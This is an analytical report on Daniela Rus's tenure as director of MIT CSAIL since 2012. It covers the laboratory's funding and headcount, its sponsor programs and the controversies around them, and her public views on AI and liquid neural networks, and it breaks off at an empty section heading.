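# Daniela Rus as Director of MIT CSAIL since 2012, and Her Public Views on AI

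## CSAIL in 2012 and its growth under Rus

Daniela Rus, a roboticist, has directed the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since May 2012. CSAIL is MIT's largest research laboratory, and about two thirds of its members are students. Its research covers nearly every part of computing, from the mathematics of algorithms to robots and medical software. Government agencies and companies fund most of this work. Rus also speaks and writes for the public about the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a subject in which CSAIL has a large stake.

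The laboratory grew out of Project MAC, a 1963 MIT computing project. By the end of the century, MIT had both a Laboratory for Computer Science and an Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It merged them on July 1, 2003, according to Wikiwand's *MIT Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Victor Zue, who had run the Laboratory for Computer Science, co-directed the merged laboratory for four years and then directed it alone for four more, as MIT News reported when his successor took over in 2011.

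### Groups, investigators and the director

CSAIL's basic unit is the research group. A principal investigator, usually a professor, leads each group and is responsible for its grants. The other members are graduate students, undergraduates, postdoctoral researchers and research staff. When a company wants to fund a project, it agrees on the scope and the amount with the researcher, according to *General Information*, MIT CSAIL Alliances' guide for prospective corporate members.

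Professors at CSAIL also belong to academic departments. The largest of these, electrical engineering and computer science, had 133 faculty members in 2019, and MIT listed CSAIL as one of four laboratories where they did their research. A professor's research group is therefore affected by decisions made by the department and sponsors as well as by the laboratory's director.

In the 2017 report on CSAIL to MIT's president, Rus listed the director's duties as devising strategies for growth, raising funds, setting laboratory policies and examining promotion cases. The director also appoints the associate directors, the chief operating officer and an executive cabinet of professors, which met twice a month in 2017 and weekly by 2019. A committee under one of those professors allocates space, which is a real source of influence because the building is crowded. None of these powers lets the director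 choose what professors study with grants they have won. The director can bring in money for a theme and invite proposals, but cannot order anyone to apply.

### How Rus came to the post

Rus got the job because her predecessor, Anant Agarwal, left it within a year. Agarwal, a specialist in computer architecture, became director in July 2011 and was soon also running MITx, MIT's new venture in free online courses. In March 2012 he told the laboratory by email that leading both "cannot continue indefinitely", according to *Agarwal is leaving CSAIL to direct MITx* in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. About 120,000 people had signed up for the first MITx course by then. Agarwal stayed on until the search committee that had picked him found a replacement, then became president of edX, the online learning initiative that MIT started with Harvard.

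Rus became director of CSAIL on May 23, 2012, and MIT News noted that she was the first woman in the post. She had come to MIT from Dartmouth College in 2003, the year of the merger that created CSAIL. She had co-directed the laboratory's robotics center since 2005 and served as associate director of CSAIL from 2008 to 2011.

In the same announcement, MIT News reported that the laboratory had 900 members, more than 100 principal investigators from eight departments, and about 50 research groups in three areas (artificial intelligence, systems and theory). These figures are only a rough baseline, because MIT News had printed the same ones a year earlier, when Agarwal was appointed, and nobody seems to have made a new count for Rus's appointment.

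### The laboratory's size, year by year

Each year, Rus signs a report on CSAIL to MIT's president. The main financial measure in these reports is research volume, the yearly dollar total of sponsored research. The table combines figures from the reports with others the laboratory published elsewhere. All are CSAIL's or MIT's own counts, and the amounts marked "implied" come from dividing a later total by the growth that Rus reported.

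| Year | Research volume | Active awards | Principal investigators | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about $53 million (implied) | – | over 100 | 900 |
| 2015 | about $63 million (implied) | – | – | – |
| 2017 | – | – | – | 1,013 |
| 2018 | about $67 million (implied) | – | – | – |
| 2019 | $72.8 million | over 500 | over 110 | 1,209 |
| 2020 | $84.5 million | about 580 | over 115 | 1,187 |
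| 2021 | $84.1 million | 619 | 124 | 1,368 |
| 2024 | – | – | over 130 | over 1,500 |
| 2025 | – | – | over 130 | over 1,700 |

In *CSAIL Impact Report*, an undated review of ten years of work, Rus wrote that research volume had risen 60% since 2012, to $85 million, which implies about $53 million in 2012. She also wrote that the laboratory had nearly doubled in size, though at the time of writing it had grown by two thirds, from 900 people to 1,500. MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Key Takeaways 2025 CSAIL Alliances Annual Meeting* (2025) gives a later figure of more than 1,700 people, which is closer to a doubling, in over 60 groups with more than 900 active projects.

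Funding grew unevenly. Between 2015 and 2018 the total rose by less than 2% a year, roughly the rate of inflation. It then rose 9% in the year to June 2019 and 16% in the year to June 2020, when a large Air Force program started its first projects. More than half of the increase between 2012 and 2020 came in those last two years. The total was flat the next year, but it may not have covered the same activities. The totals that Rus reported to MIT for 2019 and 2020 include the World Wide Web Consortium, the standards body that Tim Berners-Lee founded at MIT in 1994. Her description of the 2021 total omits it, so the rest of the laboratory's research may have grown a little that year.

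The headcounts need more care than the dollar figures. They include administrators, visitors and undergraduates on research placements as well as researchers. In 2019, 790 of the 1,209 people were students. The report to MIT gives a total of 1,368 for 2021, but its categories sum to 1,523. Its table has 484 undergraduates, while its text has 186. The number of faculty rises from 108 to 146 in a single year, but the list of new faculty for that year has three names, so a change in who counts as a member is a likelier explanation than hiring. I would be wary of any growth rate that ends with the 2021 headcount.

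The research volume series ends in June 2021. Later totals exist, but this account does not include them. *Report to the President for year ended June 30, 2024* (Rus, 2024) has a section on growth, and *Report to the President for year ended June 30, 2025* (Rus, 2025) has one on growth and research. This account also lacks any report for the year ended June 2026. MIT CSAIL's website lists an annual research budget of $65 million, which is probably out of date because it is well below the totals Rus reported for 2019 to 2021 and close to the implied amounts for 2015 and 2018.

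### What 88% in ten years amounts to

In her 2020 report to MIT, Rus wrote that CSAIL's research volume had grown 88% in ten years. That is an average of about 6.5% a year. Dividing the 2020 volume of $84.5 million by 1.88 gives about $45 million for the year ended June 2010.

Inflation accounts for about a third of that growth. US consumer prices rose by about 19% between 2010 and 2020, so the $45 million of 2010 was worth about $53 million in 2020 money. Adjusted for inflation, the laboratory still grew substantially, by 58%, or 4.7% a year.

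The growth rate also depends on which years are compared. Rus reported ten-year growth of 61% in 2019, 88% in 2020 and 75% in 2021, but the laboratory did not speed up and slow down that much. The rate rose in 2020 because the end amount was 16% higher than a year earlier, while the implied starting amounts for 2009 and 2010 were almost equal, at about $45 million. It fell in 2021 because the starting amount had risen to $48 million and the end amount had barely changed.

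A more serious problem for judging Rus is that the ten years to 2020 begin two years before she took over. If the laboratory's volume was $45 million in 2010 and $53 million in 2012, about a fifth of the decade's increase came under Zue and Agarwal. On those figures, volume grew nearly 9% a year in the first two years and about 6% a year in the next eight, or 4.4% after inflation. This is poor evidence that growth slowed under Rus, because two years is a short period and the 2012 amount is approximate. But the figures also give no sign that growth sped up when she arrived.

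Rus put CSAIL's share of MIT's campus research at about 11% in 2019, which implies a campus total of roughly $660 million. A share for one year cannot show whether CSAIL grew faster than the rest of MIT. That would require its share for 2010 or 2012, or a ten-year growth rate for MIT as a whole, and neither appears with the 88% figure.

CSAIL's research funding per principal investigator rose from about $530,000 in 2012 to about $735,000 in 2020. Both figures are rough because CSAIL gave its numbers of investigators as "more than 100" and "over 115". Still, most of the growth in total funding seems to have come from larger sums per investigator, and less from added investigators.

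That makes it harder to credit the director. Investigators won most of the roughly 580 awards active in 2020 through their own proposals, in a decade when governments and companies everywhere wanted more computing research. Either a capable director or a booming field would produce the same growth. Rus's own contribution is easier to look for in laboratory-wide agreements, since raising funds is part of her job, and in the conditions that let groups expand. In her 2020 report, she acknowledged that space "continues to be a challenge" as the number of people grows. The totals do show that CSAIL remained the largest of MIT's interdisciplinary laboratories under her.

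### The College of Computing and the Communities of Research

CSAIL's position within MIT changed most when it moved into the Schwarzman College of Computing during the year ended June 2020. MIT had created the college in 2019 to bring together its work in computing. Until the move, CSAIL had been one of the laboratories under MIT's vice president for research. CSAIL's advisory board had urged caution beforehand. Rus told MIT in 2019 that the board's members wanted the laboratory to remain "a rock of stability" that would help the new college succeed.

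After the move, CSAIL reported to the college's deputy dean of research. MIT gave that post to Rus, who remained director of CSAIL and still held both positions in 2021. On paper, she reported to herself. The arrangement was practical because the deputy dean knew the college's largest laboratory well, but it removed one layer of independent supervision. Rus still had superiors, since a deputy dean answers to a dean, and Wikiwand lists the vice president for research as a continuing overseer of CSAIL.

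Preparing for the college also led the laboratory to rethink its own structure. In 2019, focus groups of CSAIL members considered the whole laboratory too large for governance and a sense of identity, and the single investigator too narrow, so they looked for a level of organization in between. The result was nine Communities of Research, which bring together researchers with related interests and began work on January 1, 2020. Rus described them as a system of "self-governance and identity".

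In 2012 artificial intelligence was one of three areas at CSAIL, on a par with systems and theory. Of the nine communities that MIT CSAIL Alliances listed in 2024, at least four focus mainly on AI or machine learning: Applied Machine Learning, Cognitive AI, Vertical AI and Embodied Intelligence. Systems and theory have one each, and the other three cover visual computing, human-computer interaction, and computing's place in society. Names are a crude guide to where people work, but the shift toward AI is fairly clear.

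It is less clear how much the communities govern. Rus reported funding of $30,000 a year and administrative support for their heads, but she did not specify whether each community receives that sum or all nine share it. Even if each receives it, the total is $270,000, about 0.3% of the laboratory's research volume in 2020. That pays for events and some shared projects, while investigators and their sponsors keep control of research money. The communities have had some say in staffing, and in the year to June 2021 they helped search for a director of communications and fill several finance positions. In the same year, CSAIL began to write what Rus called a constitution for the laboratory, covering procedures such as how it makes decisions and how groups apply for space.

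## How companies and governments pay for work at CSAIL

Besides the grants that individual investigators win, CSAIL gets outside money in three ways. A single sponsor can fund a joint program, or several companies can share the cost of a research initiative, a consortium on one theme. A company can also pay a yearly fee to CSAIL Alliances, the laboratory's industry program, in return for contact with researchers and students.

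Sponsors negotiate joint programs directly with the researchers. MIT CSAIL Alliances offers companies agreements ranging from one project with one group to "strategic" engagements of five to seven years with ten or more groups. Most agreements last at least three years.

MIT owns what its researchers invent under these agreements, and the sponsor can choose an exclusive license with royalties, a non-exclusive license without royalties, or a license only for continuing its own research. MIT cannot promise a royalty rate in advance, because US tax rules require a fair market price at the time the patent becomes available. For software that the researchers have agreed to deliver, the sponsor can opt for a free, non-exclusive license that allows commercial use. Lori Glover, who ran CSAIL Alliances until recently, defended this approach in an interview with Galán-Muros in *The MIT Playbook*. She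 argued that if MIT gave its discoveries away, its researchers could not keep building on them.

A research initiative gives companies a more formal role. Each member has a seat on an executive board, alongside CSAIL's director, the initiative's faculty directors and its executive director. The board writes "problem statements" about difficulties that no commercial product solves, and sends them to the whole laboratory. Researchers submit proposals in response, and the board votes on which to fund, typically five to ten a year. The guide for members does not cover how votes are weighted or include separate patent terms for initiatives.

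Ordinary membership funds no particular project and carries no vote.

### Joint programs since 2012

By June 2020 CSAIL had ten laboratory-wide collaborations with a total of 67 projects, according to MIT. Seventy-two investigators, more than 60% of those at CSAIL, took part.

The oldest of these programs, with the Qatar Computing Research Institute, ran from 2012, the year Rus became director, to 2020. Its last projects included street maps built from mobile phone data for fast-changing cities such as Doha, tools for checking claims in Arabic and English, and a system to encourage healthier habits in people at risk of diabetes.

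Toyota followed in September 2015, committing $25 million over five years to the Toyota-CSAIL Joint Research Center. This was half of a $50 million program split between MIT and Stanford. The aim was to reduce traffic deaths, and perhaps to build a car that could not cause a crash. In the year to June 2020 the center had 20 projects. Rus co-led three of them, and two of those were on "parallel autonomy", in which a car's computer works alongside the human driver. Other groups worked on cars that explain their own decisions, on how drivers take back control from a computer, and on giving robots a sense of touch.

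The Air Force AI Accelerator, which began in 2019, is a bigger program, with $15 million a year for five years. CSAIL does not receive all of that, as the program also involves the Air Force and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center. CSAIL investigators led eight of the program's first 15 lines of research. Rus led one on software that helps people make safe decisions. The others included faster AI programs, training schedules, weather modeling, foreign-language teaching and radar image analysis.

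Microsoft's collaboration with CSAIL on trustworthy and robust AI was holding workshops by February 2019 and had ten projects in 2020. Mohammad Alizadeh led one on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and looked for ways to do this safely in running computer networks. Martin Rinard worked on methods for testing and verifying neural networks, and Rus worked on compressing large ones to make them easier to interpret.

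CSAIL also has long-standing sponsors in Asia. The Taiwanese computer maker Quanta agreed to a new five-year collaboration worth $12.5 million, mostly on AI for health care. In one of its projects, Regina Barzilay's group found that a model trained on Massachusetts patients predicted breast cancer risk equally well for women in Taiwan. MIT reported in 2021 that Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency had joined in July 2020, with projects on robust image recognition, emergency response and online echo chambers.

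Of the four main programs, Qatar's is clearly over. Toyota's first five years ended in 2020, though CSAIL still listed Toyota Research Institute as a sponsor in 2021. The Air Force's first five years ended in 2024, and it could have renewed. MIT gave no end date for the Microsoft program.

### CSAIL Alliances and its members

CSAIL Alliances grew out of the CSAIL Alliance Program, which is still the name of its basic membership. When Glover arrived more than a decade ago, CSAIL had only a few loosely organized links with industry, and she designed a tiered system to replace them. By her account, it became MIT's second-largest program for companies, after the Industrial Liaison Program, which serves the whole university.

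The table gives the newest published prices, all from MIT CSAIL Alliances. The start-up prices come from its undated *CSAIL Startup Connect*, and the rest come from its January 2025 price list.

| Tier | Price per year | Intended for | Say in choosing research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup Connect | free | start-ups with CSAIL ties, under 5 years old and under $5 million in revenue | none |
| Startup Connect Plus | $2,500 | any start-up under 10 years old and under $10 million in revenue | none |
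| Student Engagement | $30,000 | companies that mainly want to recruit | none |
| Affiliate | $40,000 | companies getting to know the laboratory | none |
| Partner | $90,000 | companies interested in one research theme | attends one initiative's meetings, no vote |
| Initiative | $180,000–$250,000 | companies that want to influence projects | board seat and vote |
| Laboratory-wide or strategic | by agreement | sponsors of joint programs | agrees projects with researchers |

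Student Engagement, Affiliate and Partner members initially commit for two years, and initiative members for three. In a February 2024 list, Student Engagement and Affiliate membership each cost $5,000 less, while the Partner price was the same.

An insurance company that wants to learn how machine learning could help it assess claims could join CSAIL as an Affiliate, paying $80,000 over two years. It could make three private visits to the laboratory each year and send any number of employees to the three-day annual meeting. Its staff could also search a database of research and student résumés, attend monthly technical talks and hold two recruiting sessions each academic year. The company would get a 20% discount on CSAIL's online courses.

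As a Partner, the insurer would pay $180,000 over the same two years. The extra $100,000 would buy tailored visits and workshops, a place in working groups of 10 to 12 members, and access for its subsidiaries. The insurer could also follow one research initiative, with access to its lectures and papers, but could not vote on what the initiative funds. To vote, it would have to join the initiative itself, which would cost at least $540,000 over three years.

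Much of this value is hard to measure. *ROI of CSAIL Alliances*, the program's leaflet for prospective members, suggests that savings on courses and events can sometimes cover the membership fee. An Affiliate would need to buy $200,000 of courses a year, at list price, to save $40,000 from the 20% discount alone. That is plausible for a large company that trains many employees, but not for most others. Recruiting is probably a better reason to join, since CSAIL has about 1,000 graduate students and companies compete hard for them.

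CSAIL Alliances had over 85 member companies in 2020, including Apple, Google, Samsung, BASF and JP Morgan. It now works with more than 150 companies, according to Columbia University's Data Science Institute, though that number may include some that are not full members. If 150 companies each paid the Affiliate price, the fees would total $6 million a year, about 7% of CSAIL's research volume in 2021. The real total could be well above or below that, because start-ups pay little or nothing and initiative members pay several times the Affiliate price.

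Four research initiatives are now running, which MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Join the mailing list* lists as MLA, FOD, FinTechAI and SustainableML. MachineLearningApplications (MLA) helps companies use machine learning and prepare their workers for it. Future of Data (FOD) deals with how companies can collect and store personal data responsibly. FinTechAI covers AI in finance, and SustainableML covers sustainable machine learning.

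FinTechAI began in April 2025 under Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT. It replaced a broader financial technology initiative from 2018, which funded ten proposals in its first full year and six in its second. According to MIT CSAIL Alliances, FinTechAI's members include Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, American Express and SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages. Their topics include AI systems whose decisions regulators can follow, the effect of AI on markets, and the risks of AI coding tools.

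Glover, who built CSAIL Alliances, left for a similar job at Columbia University in January 2026. MIT had begun looking for a successor two months earlier, with an advertisement titled *Managing Director, Global Strategic Alliances* (2025). Glenn Wong, who had been in charge of business development, took over as interim director. MIT CSAIL Alliances' agenda for its April 2026 members' meeting still listed an interim director.

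### The iFlytek agreement

CSAIL's most widely reported dispute over a company's money concerned iFlytek, a Chinese maker of speech-recognition software. In June 2018 Rus and iFlytek's chairman signed a five-year research agreement, as MIT News reported in *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek*. The agreement supported three projects, in which Randall Davis would work on computer interfaces for health care, Jim Glass on speech processing, and Joshua Tenenbaum on AI that learns in a more human-like way. MIT did not disclose the amount.

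A year later, Harney (2019) reported in the Reuters article *Risky partner* that iFlytek had ties to the police in Xinjiang, where China was holding large numbers of Uighurs in camps. A 2016 government notice named an iFlytek subsidiary as sole supplier of 25 "voiceprint" systems to police in the city of Kashgar. Such systems record the distinguishing features of a person's voice, which can help the police track people. Another subsidiary had signed a cooperation agreement with Xinjiang's prison administration. Reuters could not confirm that iFlytek had delivered the 25 systems, and found no evidence that any university had directly helped create its technology.

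CSAIL's spokesman, Adam Conner-Simons, told Reuters that the laboratory had considered the concerns about the agreement and decided to continue, because the researchers could publish all their results and expected no immediate applications. Davis added that iFlytek had no exclusive access to his work and had not sent anyone to his laboratory.

Open publication addresses the concern that CSAIL was secretly building tools for iFlytek, but not the concern that a partnership with MIT improves a company's reputation. CSAIL Alliances itself tells prospective members that association with MIT gives them credibility.

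By then MIT was already reconsidering its Chinese partnerships. In April 2019 it had stopped taking new money from the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE and added an extra review for risky international projects, according to City A.M.'s *MIT cuts ties with Huawei and ZTE as China security concerns mount*. In October the US Commerce Department put iFlytek and seven other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist over alleged human rights violations. MIT promised to review its ties with every organization on the list, as Bloomberg reported in *Chinese AI Project Is Under Review at MIT After U.S. Blacklists Company* (2019).

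MIT ended the iFlytek agreement in February 2020, less than two years into its five-year term. The Washington Times (2020), citing Wired, reported that the decision followed a review under tighter guidelines and that some students and staff had opposed the relationship. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology chief, praised MIT for "standing up for American values".

The evidence about Xinjiang was public in June 2019, and CSAIL chose to continue. The blacklist appeared between then and February, which suggests that pressure from Washington mattered more than the laboratory's own judgment. MIT did not cut off all Chinese money, and CSAIL's 2021 list of sponsors still included JD.com and Ping An. MIT (2021) later said that committees of senior administrators review every proposed Chinese engagement for risks to national security, economic competitiveness, and civil and human rights, and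 that they had turned down some projects and modified others.

### Israeli defense funding

Since 2024, campus objections have centered on Israel's Ministry of Defense. According to a guest column in The Tech (2024), the ministry was the only foreign military sponsoring research at MIT, and its contracts at the time were worth $1.6 million and covered work ranging from fiber-optic cables to algorithms for coordinating drone swarms. The column argued that MIT should act on sponsorships that involve human rights violations. In May 2024, however, the MIT chancellor's office counted three active contracts worth $180,000 in total, according to The Intercept (2025). The objection was more about the sponsor than the amount, which by either count is small compared with CSAIL's research volume.

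The dispute extended to Rus herself on November 7, 2024, when The Tech published an opinion piece about her research. MIT replied in the *Letter regarding events at CSAIL* that student disruptions involving the laboratory had "already crossed a line". MIT accepted disagreement about research, but not targeting individuals in ways that made them afraid to work or study.

The Tech retracted the piece in December, citing major factual errors and growing hostility toward Rus and her laboratory (*NOTICE*, 2024). According to the corrections, the US government funds the grant, and Rus's group works with the University of Haifa under a contracting partnership between the US government and Israel's defense ministry. The notice described the research as basic science on the mathematics of compression.

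The corrections weaken the claim that Israel was paying for Rus's work, but even with them, the ministry is still part of the arrangement. The Tech identified the errors with Rus's direction, so the corrections are not an independent finding. MIT told The Intercept that it had no role in the retraction.

Such claims have since become harder for outsiders to check, because MIT withdrew the "brown books", the reports in which it used to list its research sponsors. One critic told The Intercept (2025) that MIT had closed both of its grant databases because they revealed the Israeli ties. An MIT spokesperson said the aim was to bring its financial reporting into line with federal requirements and common practice. In July 2025 MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, defended the researchers and wrote of "willful mischaracterizations" of their work.

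CSAIL's own lists of sponsors are no substitute. Its 2020 list omits Microsoft, which was funding ten projects there at the time.

American military money is a much larger part of CSAIL's funding. Its sponsors include the Air Force, Army, Navy and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, as well as the arms makers Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman. CSAIL itself has seen less documented dispute over this money, though MIT did contest what it called inaccurate assertions about a research fund it runs with Lockheed Martin, according to MIT's *Updates from campus*.

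### Do sponsors steer the research?

Sponsors influence which subjects CSAIL studies. CSAIL Alliances advertises to companies that they can "influence the direction of a given field" by joining initiatives or sponsoring projects. The best-documented case is the finance initiative. Woods (2025), writing for CSAIL Alliances in *Evolution of a Research Initiative*, says the initiative narrowed its focus to AI partly in response to its board members' interests. Sponsors' interests also appear in the joint programs, where Qatar's money went partly to Arabic speech and maps of Doha, and the Air Force's partly to radar images and training schedules.

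It is harder to know how much of this work would have happened anyway. Professors decide whether to submit a proposal, and many may offer sponsors something they already wanted to study. Some of Toyota's projects had little to do with cars, such as one on using AI to speed up the training of AI. But even if professors choose what to propose, a sponsor can change what the laboratory as a whole works on by funding some proposals and not others.

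Influence over results would be more serious, but there is little evidence of it. Davis and Glass told Reuters that iFlytek had not interfered with their research. They were in a good position to know, but had an interest in defending work the company was paying for. Tenenbaum, who led the third project, did not respond to Reuters. Harney's article contains no allegation that iFlytek changed or blocked a finding.

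One could measure sponsors' influence by comparing what the same investigators studied before and after a program began, or by looking at which proposals the initiative boards turned down. CSAIL's 2020 report to MIT's president names many of the funded projects but none of the rejected proposals, so it cannot be used for the second method.

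## Rus's public views on AI from 2012 to early 2024

From 2015 to early 2024, Rus consistently presented AI and robots as tools that would help people with their work. At first she played down fears of AI because it could do so little, but by 2024 her main worry was that people would come to depend on AI systems they did not understand.

### Robots, tasks and jobs

In the July/August 2015 issue of Foreign Affairs, Rus wrote that robots would extend the digital revolution "into the physical realm and deeper into everyday life". She expected them to become as common as smartphones. In a shop, for example, robots would stock the shelves and clean the windows while the staff advised customers. She also wrote that robots took too long to build, communicated unreliably, and stopped when they encountered a situation outside their program, often without being able to report why.

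Two years later, in *Remarks about AI*, Rus (2017) applied the same thinking to AI in general. She urged her audience to ask which activities machines would take over, instead of which jobs would survive. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine usually does only some of them. Software can grade homework, which gives a teacher more time with students. It can review documents for a lawyer, but in Rus's view it could not counsel a client or write a compelling brief. As costs fall and new products appear, new kinds of work replace the old.

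Rus's best evidence that people and machines work well together came from medicine. In a test on images of lymph node cells, an AI system looking for cancer had an error rate of 7.5%, human pathologists had one of 3.5%, and the two together had one of 0.5%. That gain depends on each catching the other's mistakes. If the software improves until the pathologist rarely catches an error, a hospital has less reason to pay for both.

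In November 2017, Rus and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson hosted a two-day conference on AI and the future of work, held by CSAIL and MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI and the Future of Work Symposium* (2017). The speakers included Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, and the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. At a later congress on the same theme, Rus opened with differing forecasts, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reported.

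In *Rise of the robots*, a Financial Times article, Rus (2018) used history to support the argument that machines take over tasks but leave jobs. Agriculture's share of US employment had dropped from 40% in 1900 to 2%, and many of the people affected eventually found other work. This shows that an economy can absorb a huge change, but it is weaker support for her argument because most farm jobs did disappear. Rus acknowledged that the transition was hard on a whole generation. She also asked whether anyone regretted the invention of the cotton gin, an unfortunate example because the machine made cotton far more profitable and helped slavery spread across the American South.

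Rus then joined MIT's Task Force on the Work of the Future, which studied technology and employment for more than two years. In a brief for the task force, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, Malone, Rus and Laubacher (2020) concluded that AI was unlikely to cause mass unemployment and would create more jobs than it destroyed. They thought a smooth transition would require help, and called for a trained computer science teacher in every high school and more public money for retraining. They also proposed that unions or new "guilds" provide benefits workers usually get from an employer, such as insurance and pensions.

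The task force's final report was less positive about technology's past effects. Technology had helped highly educated workers while "hollowing out the middle class", according to *Pathways to Better Jobs and Wider Prosperity*, a summary from MIT's urban studies department. The report still predicted that innovation would create jobs, and it argued that better policies could spread the gains. Even if the total number of jobs doesn't fall, many people can end up with worse ones.

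The main objection to the tasks argument is that machines may become able to do nearly everything that employers pay people a decent wage to do, at lower cost. A Boston Review article excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Robots Will Change Everything* predicts that owners would then discard workers as readily as old equipment. New kinds of work would not help, because machines could do those too.

The disagreement is about whether enough valuable tasks will remain that people do better or more cheaply. In 2017 Rus argued that they would, because AI lacked creativity and social intelligence and could not combine unfamiliar ideas. Those reasons are much weaker now that language models draft legal briefs, write fiction, and do much of the office work she expected people to keep doing. People may still prefer a human teacher or nurse, and new technology often spreads slowly, but Rus did not give these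 reasons.

### Early views on dangerous AI

Rus gave the same limits as her reason for not fearing a machine takeover. In 2018 she wrote that "fears of an AI apocalypse are hugely inflated". In 2017 she had said that a program like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, would be lost if the board were a different size. She argued that nobody knew how to get from such narrow systems to general AI, and that most experts thought it was decades away. In December 2020, Malone and colleagues still put human-level AI "at least many decades away", though they mentioned GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, as a recent step toward it.

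Her optimism about jobs and her lack of concern about AI takeover therefore depended on the same forecast, and both will need new arguments if AI gains general abilities sooner than she predicted.

In 2017, Rus suggested a safeguard of setting "concrete benchmarks" that would show when people really needed to worry, so that they could "hit the brakes" in time. The idea was sensible, but she did not name any benchmarks or say who would act on them. She also assumed that the worst case could not happen overnight, which is one of the main disagreements between people who expect gradual progress and those who fear a sudden jump.

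### Policy roles

The clearest record of Rus taking a position on AI policy comes from the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. She was a voting member on October 31, 2019, when the board unanimously approved ethics principles for military AI. The board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) records that members debated the "off switch question", about shutting down AI systems, before the vote. It lists Rus among the main participants but does not record her words. She was still on the board in March 2020, by which time the Air Force was paying for research at CSAIL.

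In April 2020 the White House named Rus to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises on subjects such as research funding and the future of work. In MIT News' *Professor Daniela Rus named to White House science council*, she welcomed the chance to contribute as a computer scientist when AI was raising "important scientific and policy questions". She has also served on the Global Partnership on AI, an international group of governments and experts. It is unclear what positions she took on either body.

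In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. More than 30,000 people signed its open letter, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). A brief search found no statements by Rus from that year on generative AI, regulation or loss of control. This account does not establish whether she signed the letter or the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that followed in May.

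### How a liquid neural network works

Rus's most distinctive argument about AI safety is the technical claim that small models are safer because people can inspect them and see why they act as they do. The argument grew out of her work on liquid neural networks, which were inspired by the worm *C. elegans*. The worm can find food and avoid harm with only 302 neurons.

In most neural networks, a neuron adds up its inputs, applies a simple function and passes on the result. A liquid neuron has a state that changes continuously over time. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, a paper that Rus co-wrote, gave this equation for it:

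dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I, t, θ)] x + f(x, I, t, θ) A

- **x** is the neuron's current state, and **dx/dt** is how fast it is changing.
- **I** is the input, such as features from a camera image, and **t** is time.
- **τ** (tau) is the time constant, which sets how quickly the state fades toward zero when nothing drives it.
- **f** is a small neural network that determines how strongly the input and the other neurons act on this neuron. Training sets its parameters, **θ** (theta).
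- **A** is the level toward which that activity pulls the state. Training sets this too.

Because f appears twice, it both pulls the state toward A and changes how fast the state responds. The neuron's effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf). If τ is one second and f is zero, the neuron's state fades with a time constant of one second. If a strong input then raises f to 4, the time constant drops to 0.2 seconds and the state moves toward 0.8 of A. The network therefore responds faster when more is happening. Its inventors call it "liquid" because its time constant changes.

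Hasani and colleagues proved that a liquid network's time constant and state stay within fixed limits, even if the input grows without bound. This is useful in a machine because a faulty sensor cannot push the network's state past those limits, though it does not guarantee that the machine will do the right thing. Liquid networks beat the alternatives in most of eleven tests of predicting data over time. They were slow to run at first, because a computer had to solve the equation in many small steps. A later version replaced those steps with an approximate formula and was about as accurate, according to the survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026).

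### The lane-keeping experiment

In the best-known test of the idea, Lechner, Hasani, Amini and colleagues trained a network to keep a real car in its lane (*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, 2020). Rus was one of the supervisors, and the US Air Force and Boeing paid for part of the work.

The system used a conventional image network to reduce each camera picture to 32 features, and a control network of 19 liquid neurons, joined by 253 connections, to turn those features into a steering command. The control network's wiring followed the worm's, with few connections overall and loops between the neurons in the middle, as *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes. The team trained both networks together on many hours of people driving around Boston.

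The researchers compared the worm-inspired system with three other kinds of network, with and without noise added to the camera images. One of these, an LSTM (a standard network with a memory), scored best in the passive test but drove poorly when they added noise. The worm-inspired system drove much better. It also focused on the edge of the road and the horizon, roughly where a human driver looks. Yuan (2020) reported for the technology site Synced that the whole system was 63 times smaller than a leading image network for the same job.

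With so few control neurons, the researchers could work out what each one did. A later study, *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), plotted one neuron's activity against the car's position and heading. This neuron gave finer control when the car was right of the lane's center. An engineer could use such knowledge to predict where the system might fail, an advantage over a network with thousands of interacting neurons.

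But the 19 neurons were only the last stage. The complete system had 75,000 trainable parameters, according to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*. Most must have been in the part that processed images. If that part misses a pedestrian, the control neurons never receive the information, however well people understand those neurons. Keeping in lane is also a narrow task, and the paper presented the network as one component of a larger driving system.

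### Does this carry over to Liquid AI's models?

Rus and three of her co-authors, Hasani, Lechner and Alexander Amini, founded Liquid AI in 2023. Its LFM2 models have between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters, according to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*. The smallest is about 4,700 times the size of the lane-keeping system, and the largest about 110,000 times.

There is little reason to think people can inspect these models in the same way. When the car experiment came out, Hasani told MIT CSAIL that such a degree of interpretability was "impossible for larger deep learning models". By that standard, the company's products are too large to be interpretable to that degree. The survey also describes them as "liquid-inspired", so results for the original equation do not automatically apply to them.

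Liquid AI's models could still be easier to study than the largest ones from other companies, though researchers have tools for examining parts of big networks. Small models also use less energy and can run on a phone or in a car without an internet connection, but these are practical advantages, not evidence of safety. To extend the safety argument to its language models, Liquid AI would have to explain how one of them reaches its decisions in about as much detail as the researchers explained the car's steering.

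### *The Heart and the Chip* and the TED talk

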